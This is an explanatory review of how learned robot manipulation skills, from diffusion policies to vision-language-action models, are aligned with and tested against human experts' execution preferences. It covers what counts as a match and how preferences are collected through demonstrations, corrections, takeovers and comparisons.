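# Aligning Learned Robot Skills with Human Expert Preferences: What a Match Requires and How It Is Measured

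## How robots learn skills, and where preferences come in

There are several correct ways to fold a pair of trousers. One person lays leg over leg and then halves the length. Another brings the hems up to the waistband first, because the result fits a narrow shelf. A robot that works for the second person should also bring the hems up first. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) tested real robot arms on this kind of difference. They defined three folds each for trousers, sleeves and a T-shirt, which differ in where the arms pick up the cloth and where they put it down, and treated each fold in turn as the preferred one. The researchers assigned these preferences themselves instead of asking people who would use the robot.

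Aligning a robot skill with a preference means getting the robot to achieve a fixed goal in the way a particular person wants. That person, the expert, may be a practised specialist, the operator who controls the robot remotely, or the robot's user. An execution preference is a wish about how the robot does the task, with the goal unchanged. A robot can fold a garment, for example, without folding it the way the expert wants.

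### Skills that copy demonstrations

A skill, which researchers call a policy, is a learned function from what the robot senses to what it does next. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write it as π(A | o), the probability of a short sequence of future actions A, called an action chunk, given an observation o. The observation contains camera images, the robot's joint positions and usually a written instruction. In *ALOHA Unleashed*, Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for a two-armed robot in which each chunk contains fifty actions and covers one second of motion. Each action consists of fourteen numbers: six joint positions for each arm and one opening for each gripper.

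The robot learns the skill from demonstrations, which are recorded executions of the task, typically by a person steering the robot. Each demonstration stores the images, joint positions and commands moment by moment. A rollout is one execution of the task by the trained skill.

Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to get from demonstrations to a skill: train a network to output the action that the demonstrator took in the same situation. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, give the usual training objective as

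L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here s is a recorded situation, a is the action the demonstrator took in it, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, and E is the average over all recorded pairs. Reducing L makes the network assign higher probability to the recorded actions. Datres and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, this amounts to reducing the difference between the probability distributions of the demonstrators' actions and the skill's actions.

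Plain copying therefore reproduces whatever mixture of habits the demonstrators had. Suppose 70 of 100 demonstrations begin with the left trouser leg and 30 with the right. The skill that best fits these data begins with the left leg in 70% of its rollouts, so a user who wants the right leg first gets that only 30% of the time. The formula has no term for anyone's preferences. A skill that always began with the right leg would suit this user, but it would score infinitely badly because it would give zero probability to 70 of the recorded openings.

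Copying demonstrations can also fail for a reason unrelated to preferences. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that an early error may bring the robot into a state that the demonstrator rarely visited, where another error is more likely. It adds that camera feedback helps the robot respond but does not guarantee that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation. A rollout can therefore miss the wanted fold because the robot learned a different fold, or because errors led it into unfamiliar states.

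Mixed habits are common in real data. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, describe some operators who reach across the table and then down to an object, and others who reach down and then across, without realizing they had chosen. In a simulated task, placing a square nut on a peg, a skill trained on one proficient operator's demonstrations succeeded in 38.7% of rollouts. Adding more demonstrations from the same operator raised this to 54.3%, while adding demonstrations from a different operator instead lowered it to 27.3%. The operators differed in proficiency as well as habit, so the drop can't be attributed to conflicting habits alone, but it shows that more data can make a skill worse.

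Demonstrators vary in how they perform a task even when they follow written instructions. Zhao and colleagues collected over 26,000 demonstrations of five tasks from 35 operators, who followed detailed protocols, and still report a large variance in behaviour. When they trained a skill on a random quarter of their shirt-hanging data, it succeeded in 30% of trials. Training on only the shorter half of those episodes raised success to 55%, but with only the shortest quarter it fell back to 40%, probably because too few episodes remained. The filter worked because shorter episodes tend to contain fewer mistakes, so it would not help distinguish between two clean folding demonstrations that take equally long.

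### Diffusion policies

A network that outputs a single action and learns by squared error has trouble with any mixture of demonstrated behaviors. If half of the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average squared error goes through the middle. Datres and colleagues state that such a network converges on the mean of the demonstrated actions, which is typically not a valid action. Diffusion policies, which Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Policy*, avoid this averaging by producing actions from random noise.

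Training goes as follows. The training program takes a demonstrated action chunk, picks a noise level at random, draws random numbers of that strength and adds them to the actions. The network receives the spoiled chunk, the noise level and the observation from that moment, and it outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the noise and the estimate:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(O, A + ε, k)‖²

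where ε is the noise, ε_θ the network's estimate of it, O the observation, A the demonstrated chunk and k the noise level. After many repetitions the network can tell, for any spoiled chunk, which part of it is noise.

To choose actions, the robot's computer runs the process backwards. It starts with a chunk of pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, subtracts a portion, adds a little randomness and repeats until a usable chunk of actions remains. The robot executes part of the chunk, takes new images and starts again. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but found that ten rounds of removal were enough when running the robot. Those ten rounds took a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card.

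A diffusion policy starts each run from different noise, so it can in principle arrive at different demonstrated actions. Chi and colleagues illustrate this with the Push-T task, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target and can go round either side of the block. Their policy went round different sides in different rollouts, but kept to one side within each rollout.

Later work found that this does not always happen. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten diffusion policies on Push-T data with equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise pushes in every training batch. On average, each policy pushed in its favoured direction in 97.6% of rollouts, and that direction varied with the random seed of the training run. This is stronger evidence than the earlier illustration, which shows one situation from the best-performing version of one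 skill. Zhang and colleagues also restored the missing direction by changing how training pairs noise with actions, so the collapse results from the training method and is not inherent to diffusion. Either way, a user who prefers one fold is badly served, because a skill that copies the data faithfully produces that fold only some of the time, while a collapsed skill nearly always produces the same fold, determined partly by chance.

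High scores on standard benchmarks are poor evidence that a policy has captured several ways of acting. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports that diffusion policies and related policies succeed on common benchmarks because they compute the action in several supervised steps with a suitable amount of randomness, not because they capture several ways of acting. Datres and colleagues found that the standard simulated benchmarks contain little variety of valid actions and that plain regression remained competitive on them.

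Preference methods often need to know how probable a given action chunk is under a skill. A diffusion policy does not give that probability directly, so the noise-prediction error used in training serves as a stand-in. The method adds noise to the chunk and measures how well the network predicts that noise. The smaller the error, the more the chunk resembles what the skill would produce. The justification, which Chi and colleagues take from earlier work on image generation, is that lowering this error also lowers a bound on the gap between the data and what the model generates. A bound is looser than an exact probability. A single draw of noise gives only a rough estimate, so the method averages over many draws.

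### Fine-tuning, and models that take instructions

Few people can supply thousands of demonstrations of their own way of folding, so the usual approach is to fine-tune a skill that can already do the task, or many tasks, by continuing its training on a small, specific set of data. When the new data express a preference, the skill before fine-tuning serves as the reference policy. Training starts from it, and some methods also keep a frozen copy for comparison. With a diffusion policy, these methods compare noise-prediction errors, the stand-in for probability just described. If the new skill's error on a preferred chunk is lower than the reference policy's, training has made that chunk more probable.

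Developers increasingly start from a vision-language-action model, or VLA. They build it by taking a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to relate images to text, and training it further to output robot actions. The term comes from RT-2, a model which, as Kadam and Parsa recount, expressed robot actions as text tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers of a network), though a newer group has under one billion and runs on consumer hardware. Many now generate actions by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns to move a random starting point towards a valid action chunk. One widely used base is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that both top solutions in the 2025 round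 of a household robotics competition fine-tuned it.

A VLA follows written instructions, but instructions alone don't fully convey a preference. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), who built a later model in the same family, explain why in *π0.7*. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, and the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt is hard to put into words. They also warn that naive training on data with diverse strategies produces a model that averages them. They therefore attached more information to each training example, such as its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, marks for mistakes, and images of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. Human annotators gave the quality scores, so a 5 means that an annotator thought the execution was good, which may or may not match what the person using the robot wants.

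### Rewards and the Bradley-Terry formula

In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task without having to copy a demonstration. Each attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Kadam and Parsa report that one such method, RECAP, more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of its tasks, which included laundry folding and espresso making. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that RECAP's training signal came from success or failure and the time left to completion. With a signal of that kind, a robot that folds laundry quickly gets the full reward even if the fold is not the kind people wanted.

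The reward therefore has to contain the preference, and hardly anyone can write down a formula for a nice fold. People find it easier to look at two executions and say which they prefer. A reward model turns such answers into scores: it is a network r that takes an execution and outputs a number, trained so that preferred executions score higher. The link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry formula,

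P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two folds have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring fold's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of 5 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

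Training applies the penalty −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) to each recorded answer. The penalty is about 0.13 when the model scores the preferred fold 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores the preferred fold 2 points lower. The larger penalty leads to a larger adjustment to the network.

The formula assumes that all the answers reflect a single scale. Torne and colleagues object that this assumption often fails for robot tasks. They argue that if one execution is faster and the other safer, which is better overall depends on what the person had in mind. Pooling the answers of several people raises the same difficulty as pooling their demonstrations. If half of them prefer one fold and half the other, the best-fitting difference in reward between the folds is 0. If 73% prefer the leg-over-leg fold, its reward is 1 point higher, and a skill trained purely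 to maximise the reward will produce that fold every time, even for the 27% who prefer the other.

A reward model only scores behavior, so a separate algorithm must use the scores to train the skill. The classic choice is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs fresh rollouts from the current skill throughout training. This suits simulation and language models, where rollouts are easy to generate. On a real robot, each attempt takes time and energy, wears the hardware and often requires a person to reset the scene, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. Torne and colleagues judge that PPO needs too many rollouts for such work, so they reuse recorded ones. Moletta and colleagues leave out the reward model and train the skill directly on wanted and unwanted folds.

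## What a skill must do to match an expert's preference

Whether a skill learns from a reward or directly from wanted and unwanted folds, somebody must first decide which executions count as wanted. An execution preference selects some of the executions that complete the task. For example, many motions end with a mug on the table, and a preference may select those in which the gripper holds the mug by its handle. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for its simulated benchmark of household tasks, where the skill must select a feasible execution that both completes the requested task and satisfies the user's preference. If G is the set of executions that reach the goal and P is the set that show the preference, a matching execution belongs to both.

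Belonging to G is not enough to match an expert's preference. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, give the example of a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. They criticise earlier work that used people's preferences only to choose where a robot should end up, because choosing a good destination does not determine how the robot gets there.

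### Rankings and named styles

Researchers use "preference" in two senses. It can mean a ranking, in which one execution is better than another, such as a low grasp over a high one. It can also mean a named style, which is a way of acting that somebody can request without ranking it against the alternatives. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) study how requests for a style carry over to new tasks. They point out that "grasp low" and "grasp high" are both correct when requested.

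What a skill must do to match an expert's preference depends on whether that preference is a ranking or a named style. Suppose skill A always grasps a mug low, while skill B grasps it low when told "low" and high when told "high". If the preference is a ranking with low on top, A is fully aligned, and B is aligned only when told "low". If the preference is a named style and users ask for the two heights equally often, B is always right and A is right half the time. Training on the ranking also makes high grasps rarer, but the robot needs to keep them if a user may ask for one later.

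Some work combines the two meanings. Torne and colleagues have annotators rank executions separately on each axis, such as speed or carefulness, and the user can then vary the target score for each axis when running the robot. Other work treats style as a matter of degree. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) study how hard a robot presses when it wipes a table, and distinguish absolute requests ("close gently") from relative ones ("more gently than before"). With a relative request, the right execution depends on the previous one. If the user asks for a bit more pressure, repeating the previous wipe would be wrong, and so would wiping at full force.

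### Motion preferences, skill preferences and user profiles

Li and colleagues sort preferences into three types by the part of the execution they constrain, and illustrate each with the task "put the mug on the table". A motion preference constrains the physical path. In this task, it requires the arm and the mug to avoid a particular area of the table. A skill preference changes how the robot performs one step, for instance by turning the mug during placement so that its handle faces outward. A user profile is background knowledge about the person. If the profile includes a preference for protecting table surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

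The benchmark contains 8 motion preferences, 14 skill preferences and 15 user profiles. The motion preferences include "speed up", "move straight" and "keep away from stove". The skill preferences include picking an object up by its handle and pushing it instead of lifting it. The profiles cover favourite colours, sizes and foods, and which drawer is for kitchenware. Li and colleagues included a preference only if people can express it in language, the existing simulated scenes can accommodate it, the robot can satisfy it without changing the goal, a program can measure it, and it applies to more than one task or layout. These criteria make the benchmark workable but exclude preferences that people have and a program cannot measure.

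### Preferences and longer instructions

Li and colleagues claim that a preference is independent of the task goal, but one can object that it is just a more detailed instruction. In their set-up, the skill receives both in a single text, with the goal labeled "Task" and the preference labeled "Preference". A single instruction, such as "Put the mug on the table with the handle facing outward", would seem to convey the same information.

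The claim that a preference is independent of a task's goal becomes meaningful once success is defined by a test. Suppose the test is whether the mug is on the table at the end. A preference is independent of this goal if some executions that pass the test satisfy the preference and others do not. "Speed up" is an example, since a slow robot can also put the mug on the table. Unlike most details of an instruction, it also makes sense for almost any other task.

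User profiles fit this description less well. To test a preference for red objects, Li and colleagues add a red object of the same kind to the scene and reword the task so that either object would do. The profile then determines which object the robot should pick up, just as the instruction "pick up the red bowl" would. Their results suggest that the profile is part of the goal. When they ran six VLAs without any preference training, each model's task success rate on user profiles equalled its preference score. The strongest model scored 19.12% on both, but it completed 97.6% of tasks when nobody stated a preference. If the success test had ignored the profile, a robot that picked up the wrong bowl would have passed and the success rate should have stayed high, so the test most likely counted the wrong object as a failure. After fine-tuning, the two figures differ slightly, so the success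 test and the preference test are not identical in every case.

Some other entries also fit the claim poorly. "Serve double portion" changes how many objects the robot moves. "Throw instead of placing" may leave the object in the same spot, but someone who asked the robot to place a bowl could fairly say it hadn't. Similarly, Torne and colleagues include a test task in which the robot puts a cube into one of three bowls, and they treat the choice of bowl as a preference axis. A person who wanted the left bowl and got the right one would call that a failed task.

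Whether a wish is part of the goal or a preference depends on how specifically the goal is worded. A double portion satisfies "serve soup" but not "serve one bowl of soup". Researchers can separate the two by writing the success test before considering any preferences. If following a wish changes the result of that test, the wish is part of the goal.

### Conditions for a match

The following list is a synthesis from several studies, not an established standard. A skill matches an expert's preference if:

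1. the robot still completes the task;
2. the preference shows on the same rollouts that complete the task;
3. the behaviour changes when the request changes;
4. the match survives new objects, layouts and tasks;
5. several preferences can hold together, and a stated rule settles conflicts.

Separate averages for task completion and preference don't measure how often a skill achieves both in the same rollout. A skill that completes the task in 80% of rollouts and shows the preference in 80% could do both in 60% to 80% of them. One skill that Hong and colleagues tested followed a pair of requests in 62.5% of rollouts, but it both followed them and completed the task in only 29.4%.

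A skill's behaviour must change with the request. Otherwise, a skill that always grasps low would seem to match an expert's request for a low grasp. Robots can do well on standard tests without using the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a VLA that never received the instruction succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that did. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that several VLAs kept their high performance on a popular benchmark after the researchers removed the language instructions. The scenes resemble those in training so closely that the camera image is enough to identify the task.

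*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) changed only the instruction, asking for a different object in the same scene, and every policy it tested mostly went for the original object. The new words affected the network's intermediate predictions but had too little influence on the final action. By contrast, in *InstructMove* (2026), the VLA π0.5 lifted a newly named object about as often as the original one, at rates of 0.53 and 0.48 over 100 fixed scenes. These four studies concern which object the robot handles, so they do not establish how often robots ignore a request about grasp height. They do show how to test for it, which is to change the request while keeping the scene fixed, using a scene where the robot could carry out either request. A mug in a rack that exposes only its rim would not work, because the robot couldn't grasp it low even if it understood the instruction.

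When an expert's preference is given as a ranking rather than a request, the closest equivalent to changing the request is to reverse the ranking, retrain the skill and check whether its behaviour also reverses. Moletta and colleagues did something similar by treating each fold in turn as the preferred one.

Carrying a preference to new tasks requires deciding what should stay the same. Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey's *PECAN* (2024) keeps constant a style that people recognise across tasks. For example, a defensive car brakes gradually at a red light and stays well back from other vehicles on the highway. The paper objects to earlier methods in which one setting could produce different styles in different tasks. But sometimes the expert's preference changes with the situation. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) deals with preferences that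 depend on the surrounding objects and people. Someone who wants a robot to move fast in an empty kitchen may want it to slow down when a child walks in, and a skill that kept up its speed would then fail to match the preference.

Several preferences can apply at once, as when a user wants the robot to release an object from low down and in the corner of a tray. But if a user asks a robot to both speed up and slow down, no execution can satisfy both preferences, so scoring needs a rule for such conflicts. Li and colleagues give the task priority over any preference that conflicts with it. When two preferences conflict with each other, they count whichever one the robot satisfied better, so a robot that picks one at random can get a full score. They acknowledge that this does not test whether the robot detects the conflict or asks the user when it should.

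A more informative rule gives each preference a weight. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019), users draw traffic rules on a map for mobile robots that carry material through a factory. Each rule's weight is the time saving for which the user would accept breaking it. If a slow zone has a weight of 10 seconds, the robot may drive through it at normal speed to save 15 seconds, but not to save 5. Such weights could also settle a conflict between speed and clearance for a robot arm, although some rules, such as those that protect people, shouldn't be broken for any time saving.

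### Whose preference is the standard

A study may take its standard from the people who demonstrate the task, the people who use the robot, someone who rates recordings, or the researcher who designs the benchmark. These people may want different things, and even one person's habits can differ from what that person wants.

Copying demonstrations assumes that people want a robot to do things the way they do them. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each participant drove a course and later returned as a passenger in cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They were not told that one of the styles was theirs. Participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the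 style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify which one that was. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, also found that only some drivers preferred a style like their own.

Car passengers have reasons for caution that may not apply to watching a robot arm fold a shirt. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with teleoperated demonstrations. They record what the operator did with a particular controller on a particular day, so a skill could copy them perfectly and still disappoint the operator when they use the robot.

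Raters may apply another standard, especially when researchers supply it. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) compares robot demonstrations derived from human video with teleoperated ones. Raters who did not know which was which preferred the video-derived ones in 69.68% of comparisons. The researchers had told them to consider whether the motion was reasonable, whether it was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether it would make good training data. The last criterion matters to robotics laboratories but to hardly any household users, so the study doesn't show which motion a user would have chosen.

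In many studies, the only preferences are the designer's own. Hussonnois and colleagues simulate most of their "human" preferences with a reward function, such as one that favours travelling far while avoiding hazardous areas. Li and colleagues chose their 37 preferences themselves, then asked 15 people how plausible each one was in a household. The average rating was 8.35 out of 10, with user profiles rated lowest at 7.73. These ratings suggest that somebody might hold the preferences, not that any of the 15 people did. A designer's rule is useful for testing a learning method because researchers can check exactly whether the learned skill follows it, but that check doesn't show whether an expert would be satisfied.

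Named styles often avoid the need to pool answers from experts who disagree, since the skill can keep both ways of folding and each person can request their own. They don't help when two people share a shelf and the trousers on it have to be folded one way. Somebody then has to decide whose preference counts, and a study of such a case should report who decided. Some disagreements are only differences in wording. Torne and colleagues note that one annotator may write "speed" where another writes "fast" or "efficient".

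People also change their minds once they see the consequences of their preferences. After Wilde and colleagues' users had drawn their traffic rules, the system showed them pairs of routes, including some that broke a rule to save time. Nearly all users accepted some of these routes. Within 20 choices, the robots' performance improved by 14% on average, and the users' rules grew more alike. A robot that matched the original rules exactly would have followed wishes that most users were ready to give up. However, the system initially treated every rule as unbreakable, so the users' choices could only loosen the rules, which may explain part of the growing agreement.

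An expert's preference can also change as the robot gains new abilities. Torne and colleagues expect annotators to judge early versions of a skill on basics, such as whether the robot completes the first stage, and later versions on fine details. A skill may therefore match the preference an expert expressed in the first round but not what the same expert wants in the third. Anyone who reports a match should state whose preference it was and when they expressed it.

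### Preferences that people can't put into words

A user who finds a robot's wiping too gentle can ask for more pressure but can rarely name the force. Robledo and colleagues add that the label "closing the door forcefully" may cover executions that apply different amounts of force. Nemlekar and colleagues note that it is similarly hard to put a number on how smoothly a car slows for a red light, so they ask people to group recorded motions that seem similar in style. In the 2016 work on coactive feedback, users improve the robot's motion a little at a time and never have to provide an optimal one.

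Demonstrations may also fail to show what a person prefers. Basu and colleagues warn that people can easily demonstrate how they drive but may be unable to demonstrate how they want a car to drive them. They might still recognise the driving style they want when they see it.

No sentence describes these preferences well enough, so the standard has to be a set of executions that the expert accepts. One can then test a skill by measuring how close its rollouts come to the accepted ones, but somebody has to choose the measure. Robledo and colleagues use the average distance between the robot's states at corresponding moments, and those states include joint angles as well as touch readings. A wipe with exactly the right pressure therefore counts as different if it follows a different path, which makes the measure too strict for a user who cares only about pressure.

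### "Grasp the mug low" as a test

Even a four-word preference must be defined precisely before anyone can test it. For a preference about grasping "low", Hong and colleagues define what to measure, from which reference point, at what moment, and where to divide low from high. The scripts that produce their simulated demonstrations grasp objects at either 20–30% or 70–80% of the object's height. To score a rollout, they measure the vertical distance between the robot's hand and the object's reference point at the moment of the grasp, and separate low from high at 6.83 cm. They chose this threshold using demonstrations of the training tasks and fixed it before testing the skill on a new task.

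With these choices, and a task of moving the mug to a plate, the wish becomes a statement that can turn out false:

*In a scene where the robot can grasp the mug at either height, the request "grasp low" leads to a grasp less than 6.83 cm above the mug's reference point, and the mug ends up on the plate. In the same scene, "grasp high" leads to a grasp more than 6.83 cm above that point, and the mug again ends up on the plate. Each holds in at least 45 of 50 rollouts, with mugs that did not appear in training.*

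The 45 is only an example. An expert who handles laboratory glass may require 50, and someone clearing a breakfast table may accept fewer. The statement covers the first three conditions and part of the fourth, since it requires new mugs but not new layouts or tasks.

A threshold in centimetres also works poorly across objects of different heights. Suppose, for simplicity, that grasp height is measured from the base of the object to the robot's fingertips. On an espresso cup 6 cm tall, a grasp at 75% of the height is only 4.5 cm up, so the test would count it as low. On a bottle 30 cm tall, a grasp at 25% is 7.5 cm up and would count as high. Half the object's height would be a better boundary for a mixed set of objects, but on a mug 10 cm tall it would still separate grasps at 4.9 and 5.1 cm, which no user could tell apart.

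The statement also leaves out why the expert wants a low grasp. If the reason is to keep the rim clean, a robot that brushes the rim with a finger on the way down still passes the test. If the reason is to keep the handle free for the next person, a low grasp that blocks the handle also passes. In an example from Li and colleagues, the mug has just come out of the microwave and its body is too hot to touch. The robot should take the handle, but a low grasp around the body would still pass. The statement also doesn't specify how hard the gripper squeezes or whether the mug tilts on the way to the plate.

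The 6.83 cm boundary comes from scripted demonstrations rather than a user's choice. The person who asked for a low grasp may have meant anywhere below the handle.

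## Collecting the preference from the expert

A user who asks for a low grasp has a rough idea of where the robot's fingers should go. To turn that idea into data, the user can demonstrate the whole task, correct the moving arm by hand, take over the controls partway through a rollout, compare two executions, or label a single execution as good or bad.

An expert's choice between two executions provides at most one bit of information, so ten choices can distinguish at most 1,024 possible preferences, and fewer if some choices are wrong. A demonstration contains far more information. On Zhao and colleagues' two-armed robot, a ten-second demonstration consists of 500 actions of fourteen numbers each, or 7,000 numbers. But most of those numbers only reflect what the task requires, and the ones that reflect a preference also reflect the demonstrator's habits and mistakes at the controls.

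### Demonstrations

To demonstrate a task, the expert either steers the robot remotely or guides its arm through the motion by hand. The recording contains the complete path and its timing, so demonstrations suit preferences about a whole motion, such as the order of the folds in a folding task.

Jain, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* that guiding a robot arm by hand is hard because the person has to set every joint at every moment and keep the timing consistent. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) note in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people also struggle to assign a numerical reward to a motion.

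People can't attend to everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen. The person may steer carefully around the stove and the overhead rack but keep the knife away from other people only some of the time. A program that learns preferences from these demonstrations may infer that distance from people hardly matters.

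Merker and colleagues also compared effort with a standard workload questionnaire. Twelve people who guided the arm by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, while twelve others who answered comparisons rated it at 3.8. Overall workload was 24.2 for hand guidance and 17.4 for comparisons, a difference too small to be statistically significant with groups of this size. Comparisons clearly reduce physical effort, but there is no good evidence that they reduce mental effort.

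Demonstrations also leave out what the expert would reject. If ten demonstrations all pass 30 cm from a laptop, the expert might be happy with 10 cm or find that distance alarming.

### Corrections and coactive learning

In a physical correction, the expert pushes or pulls the robot's arm to fix part of its motion. The data contain both the original and corrected paths, so they show which way the expert wanted the motion to change.

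In coactive learning, the robot proposes a path, the user improves it a little, and the program learns from the difference. Jain and colleagues gave users three ways to improve a path. Users could look through the robot's ranked paths on a touch screen and click the first one that beat the top-ranked path. They could also hold the robot's wrist, which made the arm easy to move, and shift one point of the path. On a robot that didn't allow this, they could drag the point on a screen.

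The program scores a path y in a situation x as w · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of measured features of the path and w is a list of weights. After the user supplies a better path ȳ, it updates the weights:

w_new = w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

Suppose one feature is the average height above the table in metres. The robot plans to carry a carton of eggs at 0.4 m, and the user lowers the path to 0.1 m. The weight on height falls by 0.3, so the robot will favour lower paths next time.

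Jain and colleagues proved a bound on how far, on average, the robot's paths fall short of the user's ideal ones. Leaving aside mistaken corrections, the bound is proportional to 1/(α√T), where T is the number of rounds and α is the share of the possible improvement that each correction achieves. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. A user who closes a tenth of the gap each time needs 25 times as many rounds to reach the same bound as one who closes half of it, but the bound still approaches zero.

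Five students trained a Baxter robot on ten grocery-checkout tasks this way. On average, each task needed about three re-rankings, two physical corrections and 5.5 minutes. The students then rated their own results and each other's from 1 to 5. Two of the five gave the other students' results a higher average score than their own. Either the students had similar preferences, or the training had not captured how their preferences differed.

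The proof assumes that the features can express what the user wants. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested cases where the features can't. If a coactive learner has only a feature for distance to the goal, it treats every correction as information about that distance, even when the simulated user is trying to keep a cup upright. Their method, which learns a reward without predefined features, did better in such cases. When the features were complete, it did no better than the older methods and sometimes did worse.

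Corrections also work best once the robot is nearly right. In a study by Mehta and Losey with 15 participants, people using two of the competing methods could correct just part of the motion. After two demonstrations, the robot was still so far off that they chose to keep demonstrating the whole task.

The size of a push can also mislead, because a person who shoves too hard makes the program overshoot. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses only the push's direction, such as left or right. Its method learns a safety limit from these corrections, with an upper bound on how many it needs, and reports when no setting of the limit fits them. Tens of corrections were enough, including on a real arm that poured water.

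Even a well-judged push that lowers the eggs may also bring them closer to a laptop, and the program can't determine from one correction which change the user wanted.

### A user study of path and speed

In many studies of physical teaching, the researchers tell participants which preference to teach. In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) let participants choose their own. Fourteen people taught a robot arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. Six had used robot arms before, but none had used this system.

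Each participant guided the arm along a preferred path, then demonstrated speed separately with the arm restricted to a straight line, so they did not have to get the path and the timing right at once. The program compared the guided path with the robot's own plan and applied the coactive update, multiplied by a learning rate. The features covered height above the table, distance from the obstacle, the side on which to pass, and speed.

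After about ten minutes of practice, participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds interacting with the robot before they were satisfied. Most needed no further demonstration when the start, goal or obstacle moved. Participants reported low mental and physical workload. One participant had a strict height preference that the algorithm failed to capture, and gave three rounds of feedback in the first layout.

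In a second experiment, all participants taught the same three preferences: pass on the robot's side of the obstacle, stay far from it, and keep high above the table. They then rated the learned motion clearly higher than two decoys, each of which broke one of these preferences. The learned motion's average distance from the paths they had demonstrated was 14% to 20% of the distance from start to goal, compared with 23% to 39% for the decoys. Given the size of the three layouts, the learned paths were about 15 cm off in each. That would be too far for someone who cared about the exact path, but these participants were judging height, side and clearance.

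The study shows that people can teach this kind of preference quickly, but participants tried only this method, so it doesn't show that they would do better with it than with another. Avaei and colleagues compared the method with two earlier ones, but only qualitatively and in simulation. They also warn that a strong preference for staying close to an object can lead to a path that briefly hits it.

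### Taking over during a rollout

In a takeover, the expert watches the robot work, takes the controls when something goes wrong and hands them back afterwards. The data show what the expert does in situations that the robot's own actions led to, which ordinary demonstrations may never cover. The timing is also evidence of the expert's preference, since the expert presumably disliked what the robot was doing just before the takeover. Researchers have begun to learn preferences from such evidence, as in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025).

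The main drawback is that the expert has to watch every moment. People also react late. If the robot carries out 50 actions per second and the expert needs half a second to step in, the data will contain 25 actions that look acceptable but weren't, unless the program discounts the moments before the takeover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) is about late takeovers.

Treating the absence of a takeover as approval is also risky. Xie and colleagues count all motion before an emergency stop as safe, which is reasonable for a hazard that the user would stop. The same assumption would be poor for a slightly awkward grasp, which the expert may dislike but not enough to interrupt.

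### Comparisons, and how to choose them

Comparisons require less of the expert, who watches two executions and picks one. The data contain the two executions and the expert's pick, but not how strongly the expert preferred it or why. Because each answer gives so little information, it matters a great deal which pairs the expert is shown.

Sadigh and colleagues used a program to choose which pairs of trajectories the user compares. The program tracks which reward weights are still plausible and selects the pair whose answer should rule out the most. Suppose a user would accept some delay in return for 10 cm more clearance, and the acceptable delay could be anywhere between 0 and 8 seconds. The program can show a pair in which the extra clearance adds 4 seconds, and either answer halves the range. After five such questions, the range is a quarter of a second wide. A pair in which the clearance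 adds 12 seconds would not have narrowed the range at all. In simulated driving, this approach found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

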